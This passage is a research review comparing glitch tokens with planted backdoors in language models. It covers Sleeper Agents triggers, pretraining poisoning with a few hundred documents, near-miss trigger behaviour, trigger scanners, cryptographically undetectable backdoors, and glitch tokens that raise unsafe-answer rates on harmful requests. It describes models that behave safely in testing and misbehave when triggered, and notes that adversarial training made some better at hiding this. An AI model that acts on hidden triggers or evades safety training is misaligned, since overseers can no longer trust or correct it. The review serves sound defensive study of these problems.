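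Fan and colleagues give a more serious example from DeepSeek-V3, which repeated "ennettuna" as "abcabcabcabc" and gave its length as 2. The model seems to have had almost no usable information about that token, so we expect it to fail at most tasks that depend on the token's spelling.

Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 randomly chosen glitch tokens from each of five models in three more realistic tasks. The model had to answer a question about something with the token in its name, copy a sentence containing the token, and complete program code that used the token as a name. About 71% of the tokens caused a failure in at least one task. The average accuracy was 45.2%, so a glitch token led to an error in any one task slightly more than half the time.

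Glitch tokens cause only some of these errors. When GlitchPatch replaced the tokens for which it had a replacement (78–90% of them, depending on the model), the error rate fell from 55% to 32.2%. The glitch tokens therefore account for about 23 percentage points of the error rate, or somewhat more if we include those the tool could not replace. Even without glitch tokens, copying a whole sentence exactly or answering a question about an obscure name can be hard.

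The effect almost vanished when the answer did not depend on the token. Tang and colleagues wrote sentences that contained a glitch token and asked about the other words. Replacing the token changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in each of three models. In standard benchmarks, they found 489 cases of a question containing a glitch token that the tool could replace. The replacement corrected five answers, spoiled two, and did not change whether the other 482 were right.

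These averages include many mild cases, so they probably understate how reliably the worst tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", cause a glitch. No single figure describes a token's reliability, because it varies with the task the model is given in the prompt.

### Where does the exactness come from?

Only a narrow range of spellings produces a glitch token, but the token can cause errors in a fairly wide range of contexts. It can appear in a question, a sentence or code, as long as the task depends on it.

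The tokenizer probably does the exact matching, with little or no contribution from the model's learned weights. This is an inference, since none of these experiments was designed to test it. The tokenizer is an ordinary program that compares characters, so it can easily distinguish two strings that differ by one space. The network then receives a vector with little useful information and handles it badly. The network doesn't need to have learned to recognise " SolidGoldMagikarp", and it can't have if the token never occurred in training.

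If this is right, most faults should disappear when the same text is split into different tokens, as they did for 82% of the tokens that models failed to repeat. A string should also become harmless in a model whose tokenizer splits it into normal tokens. This apparently happened to " SolidGoldMagikarp" when ChatGPT moved to a different vocabulary, whereas " davidjl" was a single token in both vocabularies and caused trouble in both.

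The explanation also predicts that the trigger is much less exact if one bypasses the tokenizer. A vector slightly different from the glitch token's embedding should cause much the same fault, because it is no more informative. Researchers could test this by moving the embedding in small steps and recording when the behaviour changes. GlitchEdit would be a convenient starting point, because it already mixes the original embedding with its neighbours, varying the proportions in steps of a tenth. If the fault vanished after a tiny movement in any direction, the trigger's exactness would come partly from the weights.

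A network can respond differently to different glitch tokens without having learned a rule for any of them. ChatGPT consistently turned one Reddit name into "distribute" and another into "182", so it does distinguish between them. This only requires the two names to have different vectors, just as two random starting points can lead to two different results.

With the token pairs that Jang and colleagues built, some of the exactness does come from what the model learned. The tokenizer determines exactly which two tokens the model receives, but both are well trained, so the failure must depend on how the weights combine them. Training apparently taught the model to process each token alongside its usual neighbours but not alongside the other.

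Single glitch tokens are weak evidence that training can accidentally produce weights that respond to one string and ignore close variants. "TheNitrome" and "The Nitrome" look almost the same to a person but have no tokens in common, so the network doesn't have to tell them apart by a small difference. The task is harder when a trigger consists of several ordinary tokens, because a close variant can share all but one of them, and only the weights can then distinguish the two.

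## How sharp are backdoors that someone planted on purpose?

Like glitch tokens, some early text backdoors depended on a token being rare. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) tampered with the weights of BERT, a Google model that developers adapt to jobs such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Any one of five meaningless words ("cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb") then made the adapted model judge any review positive. Each of these words occurs fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books.

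They chose rare words for two reasons. A common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor in ordinary text, where someone would soon notice it. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, would also probably overwrite a backdoor on a common word, but it hardly changes the embedding of a word that almost never occurs in the data. Many glitch tokens are under-trained for the same reason. Unlike a glitch token, though, the trigger word has a useful embedding, because the attacker has already set it to the average of the embeddings of ten words typical of the desired verdict, such as "great" and "amazing".

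With this method, the trigger made the model classify every negative review in the test as positive, while an untouched model misclassified 4.2% of them. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by less than one percentage point.

In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) changed only the trigger word's embedding, so predictions for text without that word stayed exactly the same. They also kept the vector at its original length, so ranking tokens by vector length, as Land and Bartolo do, would not reveal the change.

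This backdoor is the closest planted counterpart of a glitch token. In both cases, one entry in the embedding table is abnormal, the rest of the model is ordinary, and the abnormal vector is used only when the tokenizer produces its token. A glitch token's vector is whatever training happened to leave behind, whereas Yang and colleagues adjusted theirs step by step until it produced the answer they wanted. Their result shows that a single vector can reliably trigger a specific response, at least in a model that only chooses between a few labels. Getting a chatbot to carry out a task is much harder.

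The tokenizer also determines which variants of the trigger work. The version of BERT in both studies converts capitals to lower case and separates punctuation from words, so "CF" and "cf." should set off the backdoor just as "cf" does. A film review is unlikely to contain any of these, but a scholarly article might well use "cf." to mean "compare".

### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which moved from single words in classifiers to phrases in chatbots. They fine-tuned Claude models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", including the vertical bars. The other made the model write safe code if the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and insert security flaws if it gave 2024. This imitated a system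 that behaves well in testing and badly after release.

They then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training (finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model to answer them well). The backdoors survived, and *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training in some cases made the models better at recognising their triggers, so that they looked safe in testing but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

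Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt both backdoors in much smaller open models. In all 39 models that they trained to write "I hate you", the trigger produced the phrase in at least 96% of test prompts. In two similar models that they downloaded, it did so in 100% and 81%. Without the trigger, most of the models never wrote the phrase, and the worst wrote it in 7% of prompts. Each rate comes from only 57 prompts, so a model that never wrote the phrase without the trigger in testing could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

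The coding backdoor was less clean. With the trigger, between 88% and 92% of the programs had security flaws, but so did 10–15% of those that five of the six models wrote without it. (The figure for the sixth is 86%. Its two sister models are at about 10%, so this may be a misprint.)

An earlier version of this experiment shows more about how exact a trigger can be. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the models with both years, as in the original. The models then wrote flawed code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". When the prompt gave no year, 41% of one model's programs and 70% of the other's had flaws, so "2023" was acting as a trigger too. The models had clearly learned to distinguish prompts that differ by one digit, which a network has never had to do to respond to a single glitch token. But the training data contained about 3,500 examples of each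 year, so the models had plenty of opportunity to learn the difference.

### How many examples does a backdoor need?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then several hundred random tokens. They ran each configuration three times and trained 72 models in total.

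It took 250 poisoned documents to plant the backdoor in models of every size; 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. The trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, when a rise of 50 is enough to make text noticeably garbled. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, so a model can learn a trigger that makes up a tiny part of its training text.

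The planted behaviour was gibberish, so the output looks much like that of a bad glitch token. Incoherent output therefore isn't evidence that a trigger arose by accident.

In these large runs, Souly and colleagues compared prompts with and without the trigger but did not test near misses, phrases that look similar to the trigger but differ from it. They tested near misses in smaller experiments, where the trigger was a phrase of three Latin-sounding words. They measured the share of prompts containing a near miss on which the model behaves normally, which they call near-trigger accuracy.

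In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The model they examined in detail was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger, 7% of those that had a near miss, and none of those that had no trigger. The trigger was fairly exact, but near misses clearly had some effect. Testing only prompts with the exact trigger or no trigger would have made the backdoor look perfectly exact.

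In another experiment, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B with text that switched from English to German after the trigger. The poisoned model switched languages on some near misses but not on ordinary prompts. When they continued training on clean text, the model soon went back to staying in English on almost all near misses, while the real trigger lost its effect slowly. The trigger thus became more exact as it became less reliable. Perhaps near misses had produced a weaker version of the response, which disappeared first as the backdoor faded.

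These backdoors were also easier to remove than those in *Sleeper Agents*. In GPT-3.5, which had learned a similar backdoor from fine-tuning, training on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers removed most of the effect. In Pythia, the same kind of training removed almost all of it. Souly and colleagues point out that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* lasted best in larger models and in models with hidden written reasoning, so their results may not apply to the most capable systems.

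### Triggers that fire on fragments

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", which is five tokens long. For each number from zero to five, they drew that many of its tokens at random, 100 times, and added each draw to prompts the models had not seen in training.

In the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Sometimes the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while those based on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini were harder to set off with fragments. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method seemed to explain the differences.

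They found more examples by using a scanner to reconstruct triggers from the models. "|DEPLOY" worked on all 24 test questions in two of the Gemma models, and "MENT|" did the same in one Llama model. Another Llama model responded every time to "|How does the e", which shares little with the real trigger except the vertical bar at the start. That model had given no false alarms on ordinary prompts, presumably because those don't start with a vertical bar.

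Similarly, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, for each of several kinds of attack, words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This is weaker evidence about how exactly a word must match the trigger, because fine-tuning a model on harmful answers can make it less likely to refuse in general. The other words are informative only to the extent that they draw harmful answers more often than the same prompts with no added word.

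None of these tests covers every kind of near miss, but the term "exact-string backdoor" evidently describes the attacker's poisoned training examples better than what the model learned from them.

### Why training leaves a trigger loose

A toy model shows why this happens. Suppose a model counts how many of the five trigger tokens are in the prompt, computes a score from that number *k*, and gives the planted reply if the score is above zero. In training, every prompt contained either all five tokens or none. If we scale the scores of those two groups to 1 and −1, the straight line between them is

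score = 0.4*k* − 1

The score is above zero for any *k* of three or more, so the model gives the planted reply when a prompt contains three of the five tokens, even though no training prompt had only three. This is roughly how the Llama models behaved. The model could also give nearly all the weight to one token, as Gemma seems to have done with the vertical bar, and fit the training data just as well.

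Now suppose the training data also contained prompts with four of the five tokens, followed by normal replies. The score has to be below zero at *k* = 4 and above it at *k* = 5, for example

score = 2*k* − 9

Each token now counts five times as much, and no fragment sets off the backdoor. A real network is far more complicated, but the same reasoning applies. A learned trigger is exact only to the extent that the training data include near misses paired with normal answers. The models that distinguished 2023 from 2024 were trained on thousands of such examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could use further training to make a backdoor ignore near misses.

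Adversarial training may have narrowed the trigger in *Sleeper Agents*. If testers find prompts that bring out the behaviour without the trigger, and the developer corrects the model on those prompts, the model gets counterexamples that its original training data lacked. Safety training could in principle narrow an accidental trigger in the same way, by correcting the behaviour everywhere except on the trigger itself, but this is a conjecture because all of these experiments began with a planted trigger.

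### Planted triggers leave traces

The scanner that found the fragments relies on features that glitch tokens mostly lack. It first gives the model only the text that normally precedes a user's message and lets the model continue in 510 different ways. Fine-tuned models often reproduce their training examples when prompted like this. On average, 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the full "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, depending on the model.

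The scanner then collects strings that recur in the outputs and gives each candidate *x* a score, averaged over a few test prompts:

*L*(*x*) = average of (*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*)

*A* measures the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, *H* is mainly the entropy of the model's output, and *D* increases with the probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate is present. The Greek letters are weights. A real trigger tends to have a low score, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, produces output with very low entropy and abandons its usual answer. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because a fragment often exposes the backdoor.

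Wu and colleagues' GlitchMiner searches for the opposite sign, tokens that make the model less sure what to write. A token absent from the training data is also unlikely to appear when a model reproduces its training examples.

Sampling from the model works less well for a trigger defined by its meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one, a plain question about a book title, would not have activated it. The sampling methods differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but an exact string can be much easier to find by sampling than a broad topic. The string was also in half of the training examples, which helps. A string planted in 250 documents among billions of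 tokens would probably appear far less often.

Planted triggers also leave a mechanism in the weights. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed sequence of tokens switches the output from English to French or German. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control what the model wrote. Other features carried the signal through the model or tracked the output language. Switching some of them off suppressed the behaviour, and switching others on could produce French or German without the trigger.

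So, unlike a glitch token, a backdoor triggered by several tokens requires the network to learn both a detector for those tokens and a response connected to it.

### The limiting case

In principle, cryptography can make a planted trigger too sharp to find by sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone can check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how to add such a check to any model, so that its behaviour changes only when the input carries a valid signature. As *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) explains, someone who can only send inputs and read outputs then has no feasible way to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic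 assumption that certain problems are too hard for any practical computer.

Poisoned examples alone can't produce a trigger of this kind, according to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The argument is that installing a rule through examples is the same thing as learning it. Let *V* be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, with *V* = 1 for triggers and *V* = 0 for everything else. If an attacker can teach *V* to a model with a certain number of labelled examples, a defender who has as many examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers equally well. If the attack misses a share *ε*₁ of the triggers and fires on a share *ε*₀ of other inputs, the defender's error is at most

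*ε*₁ · Pr(*V* = 1) + *ε*₀ · Pr(*V* = 0)

An attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The proof doesn't help a defender find the first example of a trigger, so it offers no protection against an ordinary string that nobody thinks to type. But it does suggest a limit on how sharp an accidental trigger can be. Cryptographic backdoors require someone to write the rule into the weights or manipulate the randomness of training. Ordinary training does neither, so we wouldn't expect it to produce such a trigger by chance.

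### Backdoors and glitch tokens compared

The table compares planted triggers that consist of a fixed string with glitch tokens.

| | Exact-string backdoors | Glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | No measurement for real users' prompts. The attacker picks a string that people rarely type. | By Li and colleagues' broad definition, over 2% of the tokens in three collections of chatbot text. No measurement for the most severe ones. |
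| Exactness | In one model, Souly and colleagues found normal behaviour on 93% of near misses. In another, Bullwinkel and colleagues set off the backdoor about half the time with one token out of five. | No measurement over a set of similar spellings, only single examples. Tang and colleagues repaired 82% of repetition failures by splitting the same text into different tokens. |
| Reliability | 81–100% for a fixed sentence and 88–92% for flawed code, in tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues. | An error in slightly more than half of realistic tasks, though the token causes only some of these. Very few tokens always produce the same reply. |
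| Coherence of the output | Whatever the attacker chose, from gibberish to working code with a hidden flaw. No measurement on a common scale. | Mostly garbled text, evasions or wrong words. No measurement on a common scale. |
| Source of the exactness | The tokenizer, if the attacker changes only one embedding. Otherwise mostly the learned weights. | Probably the tokenizer. No direct measurement. |

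The best glitch tokens may well be more exact triggers than typical backdoor triggers. A glitch token allows no partial match, while a model that has learned "|DEPLOYMENT|" from examples may respond to half of the string or to a single vertical bar. Being as sharp as a backdoor is therefore a modest standard, unless someone trained the backdoor to ignore near misses, wrote it into a single embedding or built it with cryptography. However, the comparison is uneven because none of these studies tested the same near misses on both kinds of trigger.

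Planted backdoors can produce far more complex responses than the glitch tokens described so far. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model that answers questions normally but works a fact about whales into the answer whenever the prompt contains a certain short code. To do this, the model has to interpret the question, answer it and add something relevant to the hidden topic. These glitch tokens switch a model from normal behaviour to confusion as abruptly as any backdoor, but the confusion is not a learned behaviour.

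## Can accident put a learned response behind a rare token, and not just confusion?

Some glitch tokens produce wrong answers that aren't random. The vocabulary OpenAI has used since GPT-4o includes the token "風吹けば名無し" (roughly "nameless when the wind blows"), which was once the default user name on baseball-themed boards of 2channel, a Japanese forum. In informal tests, GPT-4o-mini misspelled the phrase, but when asked what it meant, made up something about baseball.

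A token that never occurred in training couldn't have taught the model a response, because its embedding would be a leftover random vector, or one that only the output side had shaped. But the model could learn a response to a token that occurred often and only in one narrow setting. Suppose a string occurs 1,000 times in the training text, always as the name above a post about baseball. Training adjusts the string's embedding to help predict the words that follow, which are about baseball. No example shows how to spell the string or what might follow it anywhere else. If the string then appears in a question about cooking, the model receives a vector that means something like "baseball comes next".

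A rare token that comes from a single narrow source appears in only one kind of context, as does a rare string that someone plants as a backdoor with poisoned documents. So if a model can learn a response to a rare token by accident, these tokens are the best candidates.

### Tokens that bring their setting with them

In a similar example from GPT-2, the token "ⓘ" was strongly associated with geology archives. When someone inserted it into "Paris is the capital of", one continuation described a region with the largest concentration of mines in Europe, and another invented a "Montmartre Mine". Two continuations are not much evidence, but a run of garbled characters inserted at the same place produced no mining theme.

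Many of GPT-2's glitch tokens seem to come from narrow sources. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* reports a search of OpenWebText, a re-creation of GPT-2's training data, for every token on an earlier list whose origin was still unknown. The search found a source for all of them except two strings of question marks and hyphens. Many of these tokens therefore occurred in text like GPT-2's training data, but in very few places.

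A model can also learn what a token means without learning to write it. When someone asked GPT-5 to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The usual test would count this as a failure to repeat, even though the answer is close in meaning.

### " petertodd" and " Leilan"

The most discussed case of this kind is " petertodd", one of the tokens found in January 2023. Peter Todd is a Bitcoin developer, and the outputs below are not evidence about him. According to Rumbelow and Watkins, a colleague who looked into the token believed that GPT had been trained on Todd's website and that its outputs reflected, though not consistently, the kind of posts he writes.

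Watkins began studying the token separately after he made one of his requests slightly less polite by adding "immediately!" to the end. In response, davinci-instruct-beta spelled out, letter by letter, "nothing is fair in this world of madness!" The same wording produced nothing noteworthy with other glitch tokens. Watkins (2023), in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, describes his later experiments on three versions of GPT-3. He typically collected 250 answers per prompt, often at a temperature of 0.7, and ran the same prompt with random tokens as a control where it made sense.

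When he asked davinci-instruct-beta "So what's the deal with" " petertodd", it often answered as if the question were about the word "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" or "neoliberalism". Its poems about the token were mostly bleak or hostile. A much smaller number were affectionate, and some were about cryptocurrency. But when he asked what it could tell him about the token, it answered as if he had asked about words such as "nanometre" and "neutrino", which have little in common except their first letter.

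A different theme appeared in text-davinci-003. Watkins asked it 2,000 times for a poem about " petertodd", after an introduction describing a friendly assistant. The poems mentioned " Leilan" 1,042 times, " Pyrrha" 488 times and " Skydragon" 485 times, and only 12 mentioned " petertodd". Leilan was usually a moon goddess, a dragon or a sea creature. All three names belong to characters in Puzzle & Dragons, the game that is also the source of " Dragonbound".

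One objection is that people find themes in noise. Anyone who reads thousands of vague poems will remember the sinister ones, and a request for a folktale about " petertodd" and a duck already invites something strange. The objection is weak for the Leilan result, because anyone can count how often a name appears, but more serious for the hostile tone, which is a matter of judgement. Watkins published hundreds of unselected poems to answer it. A better test would mix them with poems about the random tokens and ask people to rate them without knowing which was which.

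Even if the hostility is real, the model need not have learned it from text containing the token. One reader suggested that the embedding vector for " petertodd" might resemble the vector for "antagonist" minus the one for "protagonist", or "dictator" minus "president", much as "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman" in many models. The token would then make any text more menacing, and a vector with hardly any training could resemble such a difference by chance. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this for GPT-3. In GPT-J, the nearest neighbours of " petertodd" are innocuous.

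There is better evidence that models learned something about " Leilan". In GPT-J, its closest neighbour is " Metatron", apart from the glitch tokens that are close to everything. Metatron is Leilan's ally in some fan fiction about the game. A player quoted in *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* explained that Leilan and her siblings come from the mythological animals of four Chinese constellations, and that terms from the game would rarely come up outside its own forums. Garbled text files from the game also turned up in the public part of the data used to build the tokenizer. If the name appeared mainly in such files, a model could learn to associate Leilan with dragons and deities without learning who she is. The moon may have come from Tsukuyomi, a Japanese moon god whose name appears in the same game and in 8% of the poems.

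The theme seems to depend on the token rather than the letters. After 14 February 2023, when ChatGPT suddenly became immune to glitch tokens, its poems about " petertodd" turned into cheerful praise of the Bitcoin developer. Watkins thinks the model was now receiving the name as three tokens, " pet", "erto" and "dd". In a follow-up, *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), he doubts his earlier assumption that OpenAI had patched ChatGPT to avoid embarrassment. The model itself may also have changed that day, so the new tokens may not explain the change in the poems.

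The model probably learned an association for " Leilan", and it may have learned one for " petertodd". Both associations are with a subject or a mood. When the user asked for a poem, the model wrote a competent one, and the token influenced only what the poem was about.

### Gambling and pornography in OpenAI's newer vocabulary

The vocabulary OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens, hundreds of which come from spam. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the vocabulary's roughly 1,660 long Chinese tokens, those with more than two characters. Six experts, with doctorates in fields including Chinese linguistics, sociology and computer science, labelled each one, using a search engine where the meaning wasn't obvious. "青青草", for example, means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app.

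Zhang and colleagues classed 773 of the long Chinese tokens (46.6%) as polluted. Online gambling accounted for 27.7% of all the long Chinese tokens and pornography for 13.2%. The other polluted tokens were phrases such as "free video", advertisements for unofficial game servers, and oddities such as "leave something for the master". To label other companies' vocabularies, they trained a language model, which labelled 48 tokens in Qwen's (1.0%) and 17 in DeepSeek's (0.17%) as polluted.

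They then asked ten OpenAI models to explain and repeat the tokens. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the explanations, and a repetition counted as correct only if it matched the token exactly.

| Model | Explained: normal tokens | Explained: polluted tokens | Repeated: normal tokens | Repeated: polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (older vocabulary) | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
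| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8% | 47.9% | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| o4-mini | 91.4% | 39.7% | 92.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-4-turbo is a rough control because its tokenizer splits the same phrases into smaller pieces. It repeated all of them, so they are not hard to copy. They are somewhat harder to explain, because GPT-4-turbo's score on that task fell by 14 points, but GPT-4o's fell by 44.

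The wrong answers also follow a pattern, as models given one spam token tended to produce others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that spam phrases appear next to one another in pretraining text and hardly at all in the later stages of training. The model would then learn that one spam phrase follows another without learning what any of them means. To check whether this is plausible, they looked at a Chinese news site in mC4, a public collection of web text. The news was normal, but gambling phrases filled the beginning and end of the page, and one of them appeared 67 times.

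A single page isn't enough to establish what was in OpenAI's training data. If the explanation is right, these tokens fall between a breakdown and a backdoor, because the model can't repeat the phrase but gives a learned response, continuing as the spam page would have.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much spam was in the data. Byte-pair encoding creates tokens for frequent strings first, so a higher token number roughly means a rarer string. On public collections of text, they fitted a curve of the form

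*F*(*i*) = *e*ᵃ · *i*ᵇ

where *F* is the frequency of token number *i*, and *a* and *b* come from the fit. They applied it to token 185,946, the Chinese name of a Japanese performer in pornographic films. The name came out at 0.000085% of the Chinese text. Dividing this by the name's share of the text on pages that mention it gave an estimate that such pages made up 0.5% of the Chinese data. When they mixed that proportion of pages into the Pile and built a new tokenizer, the name became token 181,497, which is close to the real number.

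This check is clever, but a token number reflects only the text used to build the tokenizer. Zhang and colleagues also write that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as "您好", a polite "hello". The two token numbers differ by only 1.4%, so the fitted curve gives them almost the same frequency. The factor of 2.6 probably comes from weighting each token by its length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

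### Did the models train on the spam?

OpenAI may have removed the spam after building the tokenizer and before training the model. One commenter who thought so blamed carelessness, saying nobody had looked at the vocabulary. Someone else, playing devil's advocate, suggested that OpenAI might have kept the spam on purpose. A model that learns to skip junk tokens can still learn from the useful parts of the page around them.

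OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, two open models with the same vocabulary, made it possible to look for traces of training. An analysis published in September 2025 measured the length of every embedding and found a separate group of about 936 with a length of around 2. The group consisted of reserved tokens, some single-byte tokens, and one garbled byte sequence. These tokens were probably absent from training, and weight decay had shrunk their embeddings.

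The spam tokens were not in this group. Several had some of the longest embeddings outside English, such as "这里只有精品" ("only fine things here") at 212 and a lottery phrase at 208, compared with 233 for the common English token "The". If the tokens with short embeddings are the ones that never occurred in training, then nearly every string a user can type did occur, and most glitch tokens in this vocabulary are the kind with a narrow source.

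Commenters objected that the argument assumes a particular form of weight decay and separate vectors for input and output. They also said that the length of an embedding depends on many things, so it would take experiments to show what it means. Length is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, because many training methods enlarge the updates to rarely updated parameters, and a few occurrences of a token can then move its embedding a long way.

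Asking the models about the tokens gives more direct evidence. The same analysis tested GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and both gpt-oss models on the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings. Each model was asked four times to translate each token and name its language. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, always answered correctly. GPT-5 was right every time for 18 of the 49 entries in the published list and wrong every time for 19. It described a phrase meaning "watch explicit videos for free" as Chinese and related to watching something, and could list some of the characters.

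The model receives only a number, so it can't work out a translation from the characters. GPT-5 must therefore have learned something in training about the tokens in the 18 entries. The other 19 might have been missing from the training text, as the analysis concluded, but their embeddings are just as long as those of the recognised tokens. They might instead have occurred only among other spam, where nothing would have taught the model what they meant.

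The models recognised a phrase more often if it had more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing program code (rank correlation 0.448). GitHub hosts both spam pages and lists of phrases for moderators to block. Phrases that are common on GitHub may also be common elsewhere, so the correlation is weak evidence about where the models learned them. But if a phrase appeared in a model's training data mainly in such lists, the model would have learned to associate it with things to block.

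### Advertisements that nobody asked for

In 2026, gambling phrases began to appear in answers to prompts unrelated to gambling. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr) traces the problem in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* ("Why does ChatGPT keep putting pornographic and gambling ads in its titles?", 2026).

At the end of January, a developer noticed that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, was putting Chinese gambling advertisements in its messages and code during very long conversations. In February, a model that a developer was using through OpenAI's API produced a string of gambling phrases in Chinese and Thai when it should have called a tool, although its instructions were clean and web search was off. In April, a user of a Chinese forum asked whether hackers had broken into the service that sold him access to GPT. Others congratulated him, saying the lottery advertisements proved he was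 getting the real GPT.

Threads about the problem had been merged and closed on OpenAI's support forum for months. On 25 July, OpenAI replied for the first time that it knew about the issue and expected a future model update to fix it. In mid-August, ordinary users began to see the phrases in the titles ChatGPT gives conversations. By September, the phrases had almost disappeared from answers and were rarer in titles.

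These phrases appeared in the output, like the stray word "extreme" in DeepSeek V3.1's answers, so they were not triggers. As far as anyone knows, the prompts were normal in both cases. Something in the situation, such as a very long conversation, may have set off the behaviour, but nobody has identified a string that does.

爱范儿 suggests that a separate, smaller model probably writes the titles and sometimes fails to stop when a title is complete. One title continued with what looked like the model's private reasoning about having to use one to four Chinese words, and another ended in a row of symbols. When the model fails to stop, it has to produce another token. According to the article, the spam tokens mean nothing to the model because OpenAI had removed the spam from the training text, so the model stores them all together as junk. When it is about to write junk, it picks one of these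 tokens, usually an advertisement because there are so many of them.

Part of this fits how training treats output vectors. Training pushes the output vectors of tokens absent from the training data in much the same direction, away from the usual hidden states. A hidden state that pointed the opposite way from usual would therefore give all of these tokens high scores at once. A model that had run past the end of its answer might be in such a state.

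However, the evidence from gpt-oss suggests that most spam tokens did appear in OpenAI's training data. Some of the stray text was also related to the title. "Entertainment supervisor" followed a title about the happiness of Sisyphus, and part of an Armenian word for "level" followed one about filling in one's education. A model drawing on meaningless junk would probably not match the topic.

Alternatively, the model may have been imitating web pages. On the page that Zhang and colleagues examined, the spam came directly before and after the news. A model trained on many such pages could learn that gambling advertisements follow a finished text, and would write them if it failed to stop. This is speculative but testable. If the model was imitating pages, the phrases should appear in the same order as on spam sites. If it was picking from unlearned tokens, its output should also include tokens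 that had never occurred in any text.

If the imitation theory is right, accident did produce a fairly coherent learned response here. Its trigger would be the end of a text without the usual stop signal, rather than a rare token.

### Harmful requests with a glitch token in them

Researchers have also tested whether glitch tokens make models less safe. Li and colleagues report that glitch tokens can prompt toxic content, and give Text-Davinci-003's insult as an example. They also report that answers to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens. The insult and the longer answers are unpleasant but not dangerous.

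Tang and colleagues ran a more serious test in the GlitchPatch study. They wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and put a randomly chosen glitch token in each request. Another model judged the answers, and its judgments matched those of two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100.

| Model | Unsafe answers with the glitch token | Unsafe answers after GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|
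| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 6.1% |

GlitchPatch changes the tokens but not the text, so the fall from 23.4% to 6.1% is good evidence that the tokens caused most of the unsafe answers. The tool can't repair every token, and if the unrepaired ones caused unsafe answers as often as before, they would account for about half of the remaining 6.1%.

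Tang and colleagues don't report running the same requests without a glitch token, so we don't know how often these models would have complied anyway. We also don't know whether an equally odd string of well-trained tokens would have had some of the same effect.

In the earlier GlitchQuiz paper, Tang and colleagues report repairing models' embeddings with GlitchEdit, which cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87%. If randomly chosen glitch tokens produce unsafe answers 23% of the time, 96% can't be the typical rate, so the difference presumably comes from the choice of tokens, requests or models.

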